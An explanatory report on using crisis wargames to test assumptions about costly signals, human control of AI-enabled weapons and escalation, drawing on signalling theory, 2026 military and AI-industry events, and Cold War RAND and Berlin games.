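# Scenario exercises for testing assumptions about signals and escalation with AI weapons

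## How crisis exercises work and how they test an assumption

A crisis exercise is a staged conflict or emergency in which people play governments, commanders or companies and decide what to do as events unfold. The practice began as officer training. The Prussian officer Georg von Reisswitz built a map game using data from the Napoleonic Wars, and the US Naval War College took up wargaming in 1886, according to Reddie's *A (Very) Brief Introduction to (War)Gaming*. During the Cold War, American planners added political decisions, such as how to fight a limited war without setting off a nuclear one. Scholars now also run exercises to study events that are rare or hard to observe, as Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider (2022) point out in *Wargaming for International Relations Research*.

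A crisis between nuclear powers that both field AI-enabled weapons (weapons that use AI to find, select or engage targets) would be such an event. Governments already have beliefs about how it would go, many of which concern costly signals. These are statements or actions that are credible because the sender gives something up to make them or would lose something by going back on them. For example, a government that keeps a person in charge of every shot may expect its rival to notice and to understand what the government gives up by doing so. An exercise tests a belief like this on people who may not share it.

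### The parts of an exercise

In a wargame, players make decisions in an imagined conflict and face the consequences. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Wargaming Handbook* also requires friction, meaning anything that keeps players from simply carrying out their plan, such as an opposing team, scarce resources, or incomplete information.

A game starts from a scenario, a written account of the situation on the first day. The organisers sort the players into teams, usually one for each country or institution, and give each team its goals and its own share of the information. The organisers form the control group, also called the white cell, which keeps time, carries messages between the teams and speaks for anyone who has no team, such as an ally or the press.

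An exercise is played in moves, or rounds of decisions. In each move, a team reads the latest situation, argues about it and submits what it wants to do. The next step is adjudication, which means deciding what follows from the players' choices. Before the next move, control may hand out an inject, a new event or piece of information such as a failed satellite or a leaked memo. After the last move, the players meet for a debrief, where they explain what they did and what they thought the other side was doing. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, regard the debrief as essential because much of the value of a game played only once or twice comes from the players' reasons.

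Adjudication usually gets too little scrutiny. A panel of experts, a computer model or a fixed set of rules may decide the outcome, or the players may debate until they agree. NATO Allied Command Transformation accepts any of these methods as long as the players and the sponsor find the results believable. But believable results can still be wrong. Nobody has much data on how two fleets of autonomous boats would behave at close quarters. An expert who expects the boats to start fighting by accident will tend to rule that they do, and every later decision in the game will depend on that ruling. Reddie lists adjudication by the control group among the analytical weaknesses of traditional games, along with sponsorship bias.

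Some organisers run 1.5-sided games, in which people play one side and the rival's moves follow a script. Every group of players faces the same rival, which makes their choices easier to compare. However, because a scripted rival cannot misunderstand anything, the game can show how people read a signal but not how two sides misread each other.

A tabletop exercise is looser than a wargame. Participants sit together, respond to a written scenario as it unfolds and talk through what they would do, often with a facilitator and no opposing team. The story may move on in much the same way whatever they choose. In a scenario workshop, which is looser still, participants work out together how a situation could develop and may have no roles to play. The categories overlap, and NATO's wargamers count even a facilitated seminar as a wargame if players must deal with the consequences of their decisions.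 The difference matters when citing results, because a tabletop exercise mostly records what people say they would do, without making them face the consequences as they would in a wargame.

### Teaching, exploring and testing

Organisers run exercises for different purposes, and an exercise that serves one purpose well may be useless for another. A teaching game is meant to benefit its players, so a game about a blockade succeeds if officers leave it understanding blockades better, even if the scenario was far-fetched and nobody took notes. But such a game provides almost no evidence about real blockades.

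An exploratory game examines a new problem. It can reveal options that planners had missed, or show that two ministries understand the same order differently, but it cannot be used to estimate how likely any of this is. NATO Allied Command Transformation cautions that wargames are not predictive, that no two are alike, and that their insights need checking by other methods. It therefore recommends using wargames early in a study and advises against ending a study with one.

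A game that tests a hypothesis needs a different design. The experimenter varies one condition, called the treatment, between groups of players, holds the rest as steady as possible and repeats the game many times. In *Play to prevent*, Rautenbach (2025) gives the example of AI advice that some players receive and others do not. Simpler rules let researchers run dozens or even hundreds of playthroughs and test whether the treatment tends to change how groups decide. This method is compatible with NATO's view that wargames are not reproducible, because the experimenter only has to reproduce the conditions of a discussion, not the discussion itself.

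Repetition has a cost of its own, because it takes a lot of players, and people who have actually advised a president in a crisis are scarce. NATO's wargamers want qualified participants and see little scientific evidence that uninformed ones add anything. Reddie treats the difference between elite and non-elite players as an open question. So a reader often has to choose between a handful of games with the right people and a large number with people who are easier to recruit. (Language models are the easiest of all to recruit, though Panda and Reddie argue that games among them produce data about the models, not about human decisions.)

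### Kinds of escalation

Most of the relevant exercises measure escalation, an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one side considers significant. The last part of that definition is important because thresholds exist in people's minds, and the two sides may have different ones.

Escalation is deliberate when a government knowingly crosses a threshold because it expects to gain. Germany's unrestricted submarine warfare in the First World War is a standard example. Escalation is inadvertent when a government acts intentionally but does not foresee the effect on its rival. During NATO's 1995 air campaign against the Bosnian Serb Army, planners chose Tomahawk cruise missiles for one target for purely practical reasons, but Serbian leaders saw the first use of cruise missiles as a major escalation of the war. Escalation is accidental when it results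 from an act that nobody intended, such as a malfunction or the bombing of the wrong building.

Sacks (2023), in *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence*, argues that autonomous weapons raise the risk of both inadvertent and accidental escalation. If an armed drone sinks a patrol boat, the crew's government sees the same wreck whether the commander ordered the attack to increase pressure, the commander ordered it expecting little reaction, or the software mistook the boat for something else.

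The type of escalation also determines what could help. A threat can deter deliberate escalation but not inadvertent escalation, because the side that is escalating does not know that it faces a choice. That side needs information about its rival's thresholds. The remedies for accidental escalation are testing, training and clear rules on when forces may fire.

Truly inadvertent wars seem to be rare, so worry about stumbling into war may be overdone. *Wars Are Not Accidents*, from the MIT Center for International Studies, accepts that incidents can escalate a crisis but argues that few conflicts in history broke out without policymakers' authorisation. But a government can authorise war in response to something its rival never meant as a provocation. Chinese leaders chose to enter the Korean War in 1950, after American leaders had considered and dismissed the possibility that advancing north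 would bring them in. In an exercise, what the players decide to do about a malfunction is therefore more interesting than the malfunction itself.

Strategists often picture escalation as a ladder, with peacetime at the bottom, all-out nuclear war at the top and rungs such as shows of force and limited conventional fighting in between. Herman Kahn, an American nuclear strategist, drew one with 44 rungs in his 1965 book *On Escalation*. An escalation ladder is useful in an exercise because organisers can number the options and compare how far different teams climbed. But it misleads by implying that each step is deliberate, when governments can escalate without meaning to. The numbering also builds in the designer's view of which acts are worse, and the two sides may disagree about whether, for example, a cyberattack on a power grid is worse than the sinking of an uncrewed ship.

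### Human control, and why the question is practical in 2026

Military writers sort AI-enabled weapons by the role people play in using them. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each use of force. With a human on the loop, the weapon can act by itself while a person watches and can step in. With the human out of the loop, the weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further intervention. These are not agreed legal categories, as Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026) notes, and how much control people actually have depends on the weapon's design, how a force uses it and whether the operator has time to intervene.

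Human approval can also involve less understanding or scrutiny than the term suggests. People were in the loop when the US Army's Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, but automation had contributed to the operators' misunderstanding of what the system was doing. Paul Scharre recalls the case in CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026). Rautenbach cites testimony from unnamed Israeli officers, still largely unverified, that checking a target proposed by the Lavender system in Gaza took as little as 20 seconds.

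Governments are now changing how much human control they require over AI weapons, and their statements about it differ. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revised targeting doctrine without publishing it. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a syndicated Bloomberg report, describes a planned shift from systems in which a human initiates actions to ones in which AI initiates them and a human monitors. A Pentagon official told the same reporters that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. According to Arab News' *As AI enters warfare, who is responsible when machines get it wrong?*, Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the US campaign against Iran, confirmed that advanced AI tools were used there and likewise said that humans would always make the final decision to shoot. The United States also plans an Autonomous Warfare Command, which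 is due to begin initial operations by October 1, 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reports that British officials are considering whether to drop the requirement that humans always choose targets, and that drones in Ukraine increasingly pick their own when Russian jamming cuts the link to the operator. Investigators concluded that a Russian drone that killed three civilians at a Zaporizhzhia gas station in July had selected its specific target after operators steered it towards the station.

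In November 2026 a conference in Geneva gave government experts two years to draft an international instrument on autonomous weapons but no mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Khaama Press reports in *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* that the United States, Russia and Israel had opposed the approach that around 100 countries wanted. Without a binding treaty, each government has to guess how its rivals' weapons work and hope that its rivals guess correctly about its own.

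### Putting an assumption under stress

An exercise can test such a hope if its designers work in the right order. Reddie starts an experimental game from a research question, derives the variables and hypotheses from it, and only then builds the parts of the game. For a single assumption, that logic comes down to four steps:

1. State the assumption.
2. Say what players would do if it were true.
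3. Create conditions in which it could fail.
4. Compare what the players did with what the assumption predicted.

An exercise could test the assumption "the rival will see that our weapon needs human approval to fire" in a naval blockade that one country, the defender, enforces with armed drone boats. The scenario comes from Sacks, but his defender wants to send the opposite signal, that the boats will fire automatically at anything that crosses a line. He argues that deterrence is most stable when the boats behave predictably and the rival knows it. This argument is theoretical. Like the assumption, it depends on the rival correctly perceiving a setting in the defender's software, even though a boat that waits for approval looks the same from a distance as one that does not.

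**Stating the assumption.** As it stands, the sentence is too vague for an exercise to disprove. "See" could mean that the rival has heard of the approval rule, that it believes the rule is in force today, or that it lets the rule guide its decisions. The designers should write down each of these as a separate claim, because a rival may well have read the defender's policy without believing it.

**The designers predict what players would do if the assumption were true.** When asked in writing before each move who decides whether the boats fire, the rival's players should answer that a person does. If a boat fires on one of their ships, they should treat the shot as somebody's decision and demand an explanation from the defender's government before they consider a software fault. Behaviour alone is weak evidence, because a team that keeps its ships well away from the blockade may fear an automatic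 shot or may be quite sure that a human officer would approve one. The designers therefore need the written answers as well, and should fix their predictions before anyone plays.

**The exercise needs conditions in which the assumption could fail.** If control tells the rival's team that a human approves every shot, the exercise has assumed what it set out to test. Instead, the boats need human approval in every game, and the exercise varies what the rival's players learn. Every team receives the defender's public statement, and some also receive an inject, such as a leaked doctrine that anticipates AI initiating attacks or a report that jamming has cut the boats off from their operators. Both injects have precedents in real events from 2026.

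**Compare.** The designers compare the rival's answers and actions with the predictions, and the teams that got the inject with those that did not. During the game, they should also ask the defender's players what they think the rival believes. The dangerous result is a defender who is confident of having been understood and a rival who expects the boats to fire by themselves, since each may then take a step that looks harmless only from its own side. The debrief helps establish whether the rival's players missed the signal, disbelieved it or thought it irrelevant, and each problem needs a different fix. One failure is enough to refute the claim that the signal will work, at least for those players in that scenario. Estimating how often the signal would fail takes many more games, and one success is poor grounds for relying on it.

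## What makes a signal costly, and how two parties can price it differently

Having a person approve every shot from the defender's drone boats is evidence of restraint only if the defender gives something up by doing so, for example because boats that wait for an officer's answer lose fights they would win if they fired sooner. The defender may consider this a large sacrifice, but a rival who assumes that approval takes half a second will see no sacrifice.

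Costs matter because governments have reasons to lie. A government that would go to war over an island and one that would not are both better off if the rival expects a war, so both will threaten one. The threat becomes informative when it carries a cost that only the government prepared to fight would accept. Economists worked out this logic first. In Michael Spence's 1973 model of the job market, education adds nothing to a worker's productivity, but employers can still learn something from a degree because weaker candidates find it too costly to get.

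### Sinking costs and tying hands

The political scientist James Fearon gave the idea its standard form in international relations. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) models a crisis between a defender and a challenger. Only the defender knows how much it values the thing in dispute. The defender chooses how large a signal to send, and the challenger sees it and decides whether to press its claim. If the challenger does, the defender either fights or gives way.

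A defender that sinks costs incurs them at once and cannot recover them. The usual example is mobilising troops, though it is an impure one because mobilised troops also improve the odds of winning. A defender that ties its hands incurs a cost only if the challenger presses and the defender then gives way. The usual example is a public threat, which exposes a leader to audience costs, meaning punishment by voters or other onlookers for backing down. *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter, 2025) recounts that the economist Thomas Schelling had already proposed tying hands in the 1950s, when the United States needed to make its threats to fight for distant interests believable.

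Suppose that fighting is worth −4 to a defender and giving way is worth 0, so it would give way if challenged. If it first incurs a sunk cost of 6, fighting falls to −10 and giving way to −6, so it still gives way. If it instead makes a public threat that would cost it 6 to abandon, giving way falls to −6 while fighting stays at −4, so it will fight.

This explains one of Fearon's two main results, that leaders do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, even though tying hands carries a greater risk of war. Leaders who tie their hands suffer a penalty only if they back down. The risk of war is greater because a challenger who presses anyway meets a defender that has made retreat worse for itself than fighting.

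Fearon also finds that leaders in the model never bluff, meaning that they never send a costly signal and then back down when challenged. A tied-hands signal costs a leader something only if it backs down, so a leader who intends to fight can make the signal larger at no expected cost. A challenger may therefore take a modest signal as a sign of weakness. Real leaders do bluff, and the model leaves out a good deal. Its assumption that both players know exactly what a signal costs matters especially here.

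### Installment costs and reducible costs

Fearon's two mechanisms differ in when the sender bears the cost and whether that cost depends on what the sender does later. Sunk costs are immediate and unconditional, while tied-hands costs come later and only if the sender breaks its word. Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020, published in the *American Political Science Review* in 2021) separates the timing from the condition and identifies two more mechanisms.

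Installment costs fall due later, whatever the sender does. If the United States builds a nuclear base in an allied country, the construction is a sunk cost and the upkeep is an installment cost. The upkeep can cost more than the construction. Quek puts the special infrastructure for nuclear weapons at existing airbases at $384 million in total, and the upkeep of a single NATO nuclear base at about $260 million a year. But the sender can stop making future payments, so the receiver has to guess whether they will continue.

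A sender pays reducible costs immediately but can offset some of them later by doing what it said it would. A government that builds bomb shelters, for example, pays for them now but would lose fewer people in a war. Fewer expected deaths make its threat to fight more credible, even if the shelters don't improve its chances of winning.

Most real signals mix these mechanisms, so observers can disagree about how costly the same act is. Robert Jervis, writing in 1970, thought that President Kennedy's 1962 naval blockade of Cuba could have been a bluff and offered no strong proof of resolve. Quek counts more costs. Kennedy's advisers expected the crisis to continue, so the blockade committed them to months of expense and risk. Kennedy also evacuated military families from the US base at Guantanamo, which would have reduced the loss of life in a war. Soviet intelligence then reported an order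 to prepare American hospitals for casualties, shortly before Khrushchev wrote to propose a settlement. But at the same time Khrushchev received reports of a raised nuclear alert and an imminent American intervention, so it is hard to know how much the hospital report influenced him.

### What receivers did in Quek's experiments

Quek tested the four mechanisms in December 2017 on 1,707 American adults recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Everyone read that Country X had threatened war unless Country Z withdrew from a piece of territory. Each person saw one mechanism at one cost: 0, 2 or 10 on a scale from costless to extremely costly. They then rated how likely X was to carry out its threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely). These are the average ratings:

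| Mechanism | Cost 0 | Cost 2 | Cost 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tying hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment costs | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible costs | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

Sunk costs and tying hands raised credibility only when the cost was high. Quek writes in the abstract that every mechanism has an effect at high cost, but for installment costs the difference between costless and high-cost signals was not statistically significant (p = 0.147), although the difference between low-cost and high-cost signals was (p = 0.040). Credibility rose with each increase in reducible costs, and Quek concludes that only this mechanism works even at low cost.

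That conclusion looks weaker beside the tied-hands results. If Z stays put, X ends up bearing the same cost under both mechanisms, which is nothing if it fights and the full cost if it does not. The ratings were also nearly the same, 4.18 and 4.04 at the low cost and 4.91 and 4.95 at the high one. But the costless version scored 4.45 for tying hands and only 3.11 for reducible costs, although a cost of 0 is the same under either mechanism. That gap is larger than the effect of a high cost in any of the other three experiments. The wording of the scenarios may have caused it, in which case part of the apparent advantage of reducible costs comes from the low rating of their costless version.

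In an earlier set of signalling games, published in 2016, Quek had people play the sender and the receiver with real incentives. The design had a single separating equilibrium, in which only resolved senders pay for the signal and receivers can therefore tell them apart. Senders randomly assigned high resolve were more likely to sink costs, as the theory predicts, but receivers were just as likely to yield without the payment as with it. A free threat deterred 51% of receivers online and 56% in a laboratory group at MIT. One possible explanation is that the signal cost only 2 on the same ten-point scale, a level at which sunk costs also had no effect in the later experiment.

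Other survey experiments have found that sinking costs and tying hands make threats more credible, and a study that Quek cites found that a highly elite sample reacted much like the general public. So the 2016 result shows that senders can follow the theory correctly and still gain nothing from paying for a signal, not that costly signals fail. The players in all of Quek's experiments also had an advantage over real governments, because the experimenter told them what a signal cost.

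### A signal with two prices

Suppose that being believed is worth 10 to a resolved sender and 3 to an unresolved one, and that sending the signal has a sunk cost of 5. The resolved sender gains 10 − 5 = 5 by sending it. The unresolved sender would get 3 − 5 = −2, so it stays quiet. Any cost between 3 and 10 would separate the two, so a receiver who sees the signal and knows its cost can conclude that the sender is resolved.

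Now suppose that the receiver thinks the signal cost 2. On that estimate the resolved sender nets 8 and the unresolved one nets 1, so either would have sent it, and the receiver learns nothing. If it initially saw a 40% chance that the sender was resolved, it still does, whereas a receiver that knew the true cost would have moved to 100%. The sender has borne a cost of 5 and may well assume that the message got through.

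Overestimating a signal's cost helps bluffers. If the signal costs the sender 2 but the receiver thinks it costs 5, an unresolved sender can send it, pass for resolved and gain 1 overall. If the receiver thinks it costs 15, which is more than being believed is worth to any sender, the receiver will be puzzled and may look for another motive. An expensive fleet of autonomous boats could then look like preparation for an attack.

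Even when both parties agree on a signal's cost, the receiver is convinced only if it thinks that cost exceeds what a bluffer would gain from being believed. If the receiver thinks an unresolved sender would gain 6, it will not expect a cost of 5 to deter that sender. The sender usually has no way to check the receiver's estimate of either the cost or the gain.

### The four mechanisms applied to AI

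In 2023 Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied Quek's scheme to AI in *Decoding Intentions*, a report for CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University. They examined signals about military AI, the release of large language models, and AI that respects democratic values. The table below gives one military and one company example of each mechanism, adapted from the kinds of measures they list.

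| Mechanism | Military example | Company example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | A government promises in public that a person will approve every strike | A developer promises in public to test each model before release |
| Sunk costs | A defence ministry builds a large testbed for autonomous weapons | A developer registers its algorithms voluntarily and pays the fees |
| Installment costs | An air force accepts repeated outside checks of its drones' software | A developer accounts each year for how it uses its AI chips |
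| Reducible costs | A navy pays for targeting software that operators can understand, and has fewer accidents if it keeps them in charge as promised | A developer pays for more interpretable models, and wins cautious customers if it releases them as promised |

Small details can change what these examples reveal. If the law makes every developer register, registration is a signal from the government, and a receiver learns little from it about any one company. A developer might want interpretable models anyway because they are easier to fix, and a receiver who suspects this will subtract from the signal's cost whatever the developer would have spent regardless.

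Senders can also incur costs they did not intend. CSET's example is American support for "democratic AI", which expresses a commitment to certain values but may alienate partners who do not share them and expose the United States to charges of hypocrisy.

### Why a company may count the cost differently

CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* points out that companies may think about the cost of a signal differently from governments and from companies in other countries. For a company, the cost is mostly lost revenue, staff and investor confidence, while for a government it is lost security, votes and standing with its allies. Neither has much practice in judging how costly a signal is to the other.

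Anthropic's handling of one model shows how far estimates of a signal's cost can diverge. On April 7, 2026, the company published a 244-page system card, a document describing a model's abilities and risks, for Claude Mythos Preview, but withheld the model from general release because of its cyberattack skills. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* reports that selected technology partners got access so that defenders could get ahead. Anthropic had made a similar decision earlier, when it held back its Claude chatbot until another company had released a similarly capable product. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner classed that decision as an installment cost.

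Withholding Mythos was an expensive signal if AI companies have only a few months after release before competition squeezes their margins, as the policy analyst Dean Ball argued in remarks about government limits on access (quoted in Willison, 2026). Every week of delay uses up part of that time. But *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, by the cognitive scientist and frequent industry critic Gary Marcus, notes that Anthropic's valuation leapt after the announcement and that the company released the model two months later with some guardrails added. If the publicity was worth more than the lost sales, a company with no interest in safety would have done the same. A foreign ministry without access to the company's books could defend either view.

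The people who punish a broken promise also differ. A company's pledge ties its hands only if customers or investors care about a breach and can detect one. This is one reason CNAS (2026) urges policymakers to make AI companies more transparent.

Foreign governments must also judge whether a pledge comes from a company or from its government. Chinese military researchers consistently linked the achievements of Google DeepMind, which built the Go-playing system AlphaGo, to American state power, according to research cited in *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026). Someone who sees capabilities this way may also take an American company's limits on military use as a sign of restraint by the United States.

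Events in 2026 made that a poor inference. In March, Drew's *Anthropic Has a Strong Legal Case Against Trump's DoD* (2026) reported that the Defense Department had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk and that the company planned to sue. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that a national security directive on June 5 required US agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology. Such limits now cost a company government business, so they are a stronger signal of what the company wants. But they are a weaker signal about the state, which has shown it will look for another supplier. An exercise can capture this difference only if someone plays the company.

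### Handing the trigger to a machine

A threat to fire automatically seems an ideal way of tying hands. A leader who would shrink from nuclear war may not be believed when threatening one, but a computer would launch regardless of the consequences unless someone had programmed it to take them into account. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) tested this argument on British Members of Parliament and two representative samples of the British public. Respondents read about a future Russian invasion of Estonia and a Russian warning to NATO countries not to help. The researchers randomly varied whether the warning was ambiguous, explicitly nuclear, or explicitly nuclear and backed by an automated launch system.

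Explicit nuclear threats were more credible than ambiguous ones, and respondents were more willing to give in to them. All three samples also gave some evidence that automation made a threat more credible or effective, though Schwartz and Horowitz describe this evidence as somewhat inconsistent. The automated threat also had a downside for the side making it. Compared with an ambiguous threat, it made members of the public see Russia as more dangerous and support higher military spending. The public also thought automation made accidental nuclear use more likely, but the politicians did not.

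The respondents learned about the automation from the scenario, but a real government would have to find out for itself. Horowitz's reworking of the Cuban blockade shows how hard that is. In this version, autonomous ships hold the blockade line in 1962 and are set to fire at any vessel that crosses it. In theory, Khrushchev can't win by outbluffing Kennedy, because Kennedy has handed the decision to the ships. But the threat works only if Khrushchev believes that the ships will fire by themselves and that Kennedy will not switch them off.

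Kennedy could announce the setting, but the Soviets would know he had a reason to exaggerate. He could let Soviet engineers inspect the software, but that would teach them how to defeat it, and his own engineers could change it the next day. A test shot at an empty hull would prove only that the ships are able to fire automatically, not that they would do so in a crisis. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, notes that other states can't directly observe how autonomous a system is, and that leaders generally avoid tying their hands so they can control escalation. A rival who knows this has good reason to suspect an off switch. Kennedy would be like a driver in a game of chicken who has torn out the steering wheel but can't show it to the other driver.

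The Soviet Union's Perimeter system, often called Dead Hand, supports the sceptics, because it is better evidence that machines can reassure the side that owns them than that they can signal to a rival. If it detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and lost contact with the leadership, it would pass launch authority to officers in a protected bunker. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) uses it as an example of a credible commitment that would have left little chance to de-escalate. But the Soviets did not tell the Americans about it, so it could not deter them. Former Soviet officers said that its purpose was to calm their own leaders, who would feel less pressure to launch on an ambiguous warning if they knew that retaliation would follow anyway. Accounts differ on how the system worked and whether it was ever fully deployed.

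Delegation can therefore bind the sender without impressing the receiver. This is the worst combination, because the sender has given up control and thinks it has sent a very costly signal, while the receiver dismisses it as a boast and continues as before.

Promises to keep people in charge are just as hard to check, and receivers may not know what the promise is. Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that Pentagon officials and world leaders often cite a nonexistent American requirement for a human in the loop. A rival who believes the requirement is real will think the United States would have to break its own rules to let a weapon fire by itself, while American commanders know that it would not.

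### Why reassurance is harder than a threat

A government signals resolve to make its rival expect a fight, and reassures to do the opposite. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, gives three reasons why a government often can't reassure a rival by reversing the methods it uses to signal resolve.

A rising state that behaves well today may be too weak to behave badly, so its rival learns little about how it will act later. The rival learns more from the state's threats, because the state will be more willing to fight as it grows stronger.

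A signal's credibility depends on how much it would hurt a dishonest sender, but reassurance usually hurts honest senders too. A leader who really will fight loses nothing by tying their hands, because they never expect to back down. But a peaceful navy that makes its boats wait for human approval slows them against every enemy. Some peaceful governments will decide that they cannot accept this disadvantage, so a rival who treats the lack of a signal as proof of hostility will misjudge them.

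Finally, the receiver may not know which issue a friendly act concerns. A country that keeps people in charge of its drone boats may be showing restraint towards its rival or trying to avoid hitting fishing vessels. In a dispute over an island, each side has reason to be open about what it cares about most, since that is where it wants concessions. But a hostile state that wants to seem friendly has reason to be unclear about this.

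The two tasks also overlap. A threat to fire on any ship that crosses a line works only if ships that stay behind it are safe, so the defender has to appear willing to hold fire on ships that stay back as well as to shoot those that cross.

Patell and Guest consider the hardest case, in which the United States might gain AI powerful enough to threaten other states' survival. Rivals who expected this might attack first. Patell and Guest ask how Washington could convince rivals that it would not use such an advantage, and they find that sunk costs are almost useless for this.

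In the earlier example, the signal was a threat, and being believed was worth 10 to the honest sender and 3 to the dishonest one. Here being believed is worth more to the dishonest sender, because an aggressive state that avoids an attack now can dominate everyone later. Suppose it is worth 10 to the aggressive state and 3 to the restrained one. Both will pay a cost of 2, but only the aggressive state will pay a cost of 5, so no sunk cost can identify the restrained state. Installment costs fail for the same reason.

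Tying hands could work in principle, but only if the penalty exceeded everything an aggressive government hoped to gain. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country profited. Other governments might no longer be able to impose a penalty. Intentions can also change, because leaders leave office and those who stay may want different things once they have more power. Patell and Guest call this the type shift problem.

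Patell and Guest see more promise in reducible costs. The United States could place a large number of AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely as long as it kept its word. If it attacked, the host could seize or destroy them. This plan faces serious objections. A state with very powerful AI might not miss the chips, or might take them back by force, and Patell and Guest say that no American government seems likely to agree to such a plan today. They are more hopeful about cases in which rivals are unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible or whether the United States will get one. Such a rival may need only enough reassurance to conclude that a preventive war is not worth the risk. How much reassurance that takes depends, again, on the rival's own estimates.

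### Five assumptions to test

Imbrie, Daniels and Toner recommended including costly signals in tabletop exercises with allies and competitors, so that governments could clarify their assumptions before a crisis. At least five assumptions are worth testing:

1. Everyone puts roughly the same price on the signal. This fails if the sender thinks that it has made a serious sacrifice while the rival, an ally or a company in the same game thinks that it was cheap.
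2. The receiver can see the signal and tell whether it is still in force. The drone-boat exercise described earlier tests this for a rule on human approval.
3. A company's pledge counts as its state's pledge. Foreign players may read a developer's limits on military use as national policy, or may ignore them because they expect the government to override the company.
4. The sender cannot quietly undo the commitment. The rival's players may expect someone to switch off an automatic weapon at the last minute, or expect the next government to drop a promise of restraint.
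5. A dishonest sender would not have sent the same signal. If the receiving team can explain why a bluffer or an aggressor would also have paid, the signal has failed, even if both teams agree to the dollar on what it cost.

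## Nuclear crisis games of the Cold War and since

No two countries have ever fought a war in which both used nuclear weapons, so planners have relied heavily on games to study how one might begin. American games from the 1950s onwards are unusually well documented. In many of them, the two sides gave different weight to the same signals.

### Two games at RAND

In the mid-1950s, two groups at the RAND Corporation, a California research institute that worked mainly for the US Air Force, built rival games, both called the Cold War Game. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (Emery, 2021) compares them using RAND's archives.

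RAND's mathematicians built the first of these games. Players jointly managed 19 countries with simple economies, and they traded, formed alliances and fought in full view of each other's boards. Olaf Helmer, one of the designers, wanted a player to work like an analogue computer, taking in stimuli and producing strategic decisions. Fixed rules set the results of a hydrogen-bomb attack. In one category, the target lost half its capital and 30% of both its population and its military strength. The players were quick to use the bomb. In one session, the United States and the Soviet Union opened with hydrogen bombs, and a third player, running an invented Middle Eastern power, then occupied them both. The final session also ended in atomic war.

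RAND's social scientists thought this was absurd and designed a game with almost no fixed rules. Players acted as governments and could try anything their government might plausibly do. They sent their moves secretly to referees, who could leak part of a move to the other side or distort it. A "Committee on Nature" added famines, riots and the deaths of important people. The group played four rounds between February 1955 and April 1956, the last with three senior American diplomats, and nobody used a nuclear weapon. W. P. Davison of RAND observed that people who had called for bold policies in print usually played as cautiously as the leaders they had criticised.

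Emery's explanation is that realism made players feel the weight of their decisions, which engaged their moral intuitions even though nobody argued in moral terms. That may be right, but the two games also differed in their rules, their players and how much each side could see. Emery concedes that the mathematicians' players may not have taken the game seriously. The damage table alone could also explain the difference. Players knew in advance how much damage a hydrogen bomb would do, and a country that had just lost 30% of its people could carry on playing the next year. Real leaders have no such table, and they can't see how much damage their rivals expect.

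### Berlin, 1961

The social scientists' format spread to MIT, and from there a version of it reached the top of the US government. East Germany began to close the border in Berlin on August 13, 1961. Nine days later Paul Nitze, then an assistant secretary of defense, invited officials from the White House, the State Department, the Pentagon and the CIA to spend a weekend playing out the crisis (Nitze, 1961, *Proposed Game on the Berlin Situation*). Thomas Schelling, the economist who had written about tying hands, came up with the idea for the game, and the players included Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor.

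The plan called for a Soviet and an American team of no more than four people each. In each of four sessions, a team had to write down its next move, what it expected the other side to do, and how it would respond to each possibility. The control team then projected both strategies forward and gave the two teams different intelligence about what had happened. After the fourth session, each team could read everything the other had written. This is a good way to find misread signals, because players can compare what they thought their rival intended with what it actually intended. Nitze wanted players to experience several problems, including conveying intent through actions and judging how the enemy interprets those actions. He also warned that a single game could not test a policy.

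The archive entry for the Hoover Institution's *BERLIN CRISIS Game, 1961* (1961) records one game on September 8–11 and another at Camp David at the end of the month. Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs the wargaming programme at the Hoover Institution, describes a local incident that grew into a nuclear showdown. The two sides did some fighting with conventional weapons but used no nuclear weapons, and they finished close to where they had started. Both teams thought they had won, so each could credit its own firmness and expect the other to give way next time.

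The assumption that a clash over Berlin would quickly turn nuclear held up worst in these games. In an interview for WGBH, a participant in several of them recalled that the organisers of the first had meant to study events at the headquarters of America's nuclear bombers, because they expected the war to reach that level so fast. After many games, almost nothing had happened there. Control teams fed the players false information to provoke them, but it rarely worked. The participant said this was because senior American officials would not do anything in a game that they would consider reckless in real life, and because they assumed that Soviet leaders were much the same.

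The second reason limits what we can learn from the games about Moscow. Officials from Washington played the Soviets, so when an American column drove towards Berlin with orders to fire only if fired upon, the people interpreting that signal shared the assumptions of those who sent it. Even if the two American teams understood each other well, that would not show that a Soviet leader would have understood either of them.

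Another of these games tested an agreement between the United States, Britain, France and West Germany that divided a crisis into stages and settled the response to each in advance. The players had the same arguments as before, but now about which stage they had reached. A government that commits itself to act once a line is crossed may likewise end up arguing with its allies, as well as its rival, about whether that has happened.

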